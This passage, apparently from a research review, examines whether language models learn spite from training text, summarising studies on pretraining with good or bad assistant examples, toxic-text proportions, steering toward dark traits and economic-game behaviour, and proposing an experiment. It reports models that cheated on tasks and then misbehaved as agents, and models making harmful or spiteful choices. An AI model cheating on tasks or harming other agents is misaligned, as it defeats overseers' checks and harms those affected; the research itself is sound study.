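A model that chose at random would pick the harmful option half the time, so the difference between 45% and 51% may be due as much to random guessing as to a preference for harm. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the extra bad examples made no difference. The good examples reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%. Examples of an assistant behaving well therefore had a much larger and more reliable effect than examples of one behaving badly.

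This is only indirectly relevant to spite. The documents and the questions were both about AI systems, so the model could directly apply what it had learned. A story about a spiteful landlord might teach a model about landlords without changing how it behaves as an assistant.

### After assistant training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made harmful choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given good examples. Differences in pretraining can therefore persist after assistant training. However, after this training, the model given bad examples behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text.

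Li and colleagues found a similar reversal using two common forms of assistant training, in which a model either imitates good answers or learns to prefer the better of two answers.

| Share of 4chan text | Base model | After imitating good answers | After learning to prefer better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 39 | 39 |
| 10% | 50 | 38 | 27 |

The researchers think a model that sees more toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress more precisely. If spite works the same way, removing every spiteful passage from the training text could make the assistant harder to correct. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the best proportion of toxic text for a large model may be quite different.

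In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) amplified patterns of activity linked to dark traits inside a version of Llama that had already received assistant training. The model became much more exploitative, aggressive and callous, but could still work out what other people felt. Assistant training had evidently suppressed these traits without erasing them, which is unsurprising in a model that can write a convincing villain. The experiment didn't measure how often the model would be cruel without such interference.

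Assistant training can also improve a model's behavior in some settings but not others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on tasks and then began to misbehave more generally. Ordinary assistant training made them behave well in conversations, but they kept misbehaving when they worked on tasks as agents. The misbehavior disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. A model that is polite in conversation may therefore behave differently when it competes with another agent for a resource.

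*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their assistant-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one of the games, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value each round, and got nothing if they never agreed. The assistant-trained models were usually better at predicting responses to the first offer, but from the second round on, the base models were better in 82 comparisons and the assistant-trained models in 4.

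The researchers argue that assistant training shifts a model toward behavior people approve of, and away from the retaliation that builds up over repeated play. This fits the idea that base models learn about revenge and that later training makes it less prominent. But a player may also reject an offer in the hope of a better one, and the comparison does not distinguish that motive from revenge. The researchers also scored models by correlation, which ignores the overall level. A model that predicted rejection rates of 10, 20 and 30% would score the same as one that predicted 60, 70 and 80%.

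If models had absorbed human spite, they should play economic games much as people do, but so far the resemblance is poor. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested small and medium-sized models on the public goods game from the 16-city experiment. Three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest did the opposite. Models that had just lost tokens to punishment were no more likely to punish in the next round, although revenge is a leading explanation for antisocial punishment in people. The results also changed with the wording. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), one model gave up four points to lower a rival's score, while two others always chose the option that benefited both sides. Since developers draw on much of the same web text, these differences suggest that later training and the details of the task matter a great deal.

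### A decisive measurement

Researchers could settle the question by changing the amount of spite in the training text while keeping everything else the same. They would first need to know how much the text already contains. Human coders could take a random sample of passages in which someone could harm another person at some loss to themselves, and note whether the other person had provoked it, whether the harm brought any gain and whether the narrator approved. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index for finding problematic content in FineWeb. Such an index would help researchers collect examples, but they would still need a random sample to estimate how common those examples are.

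The researchers could then train some copies of a model on ordinary text, some on text without unprovoked spite, and some on text with more of it. The added passages should condemn the harm in some copies and approve of it in others. All the copies would need the same assistant training, and each version would need several training runs, since Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one per version.

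The final test would resemble a one-sided destruction game. A model has no use for money, so giving up points in an imaginary game may not sacrifice anything it was trained to pursue. It would be better to have the model give up progress on its own task. An agent could slow down its work to set back another agent's work, slow down by the same amount to help the other agent, or do neither. Researchers could then estimate w by varying the size of the slowdown and the damage.

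*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) presents a way to estimate a model's preferences separately from its mistakes, which is essential when harm is rare. However, the method limits the weight on the partner's payoff to between 0 and 1, and it would have to allow negative values to detect spite.

If the copies trained on more spite did more harm to peaceful agents, even after assistant training, the worry would be justified. If they harmed only agents that had attacked first, they would have learned revenge. If all the copies behaved alike, any spite in future systems would more likely come from the other sources that Macé and colleagues describe, such as training that rewards a model for beating its rivals.
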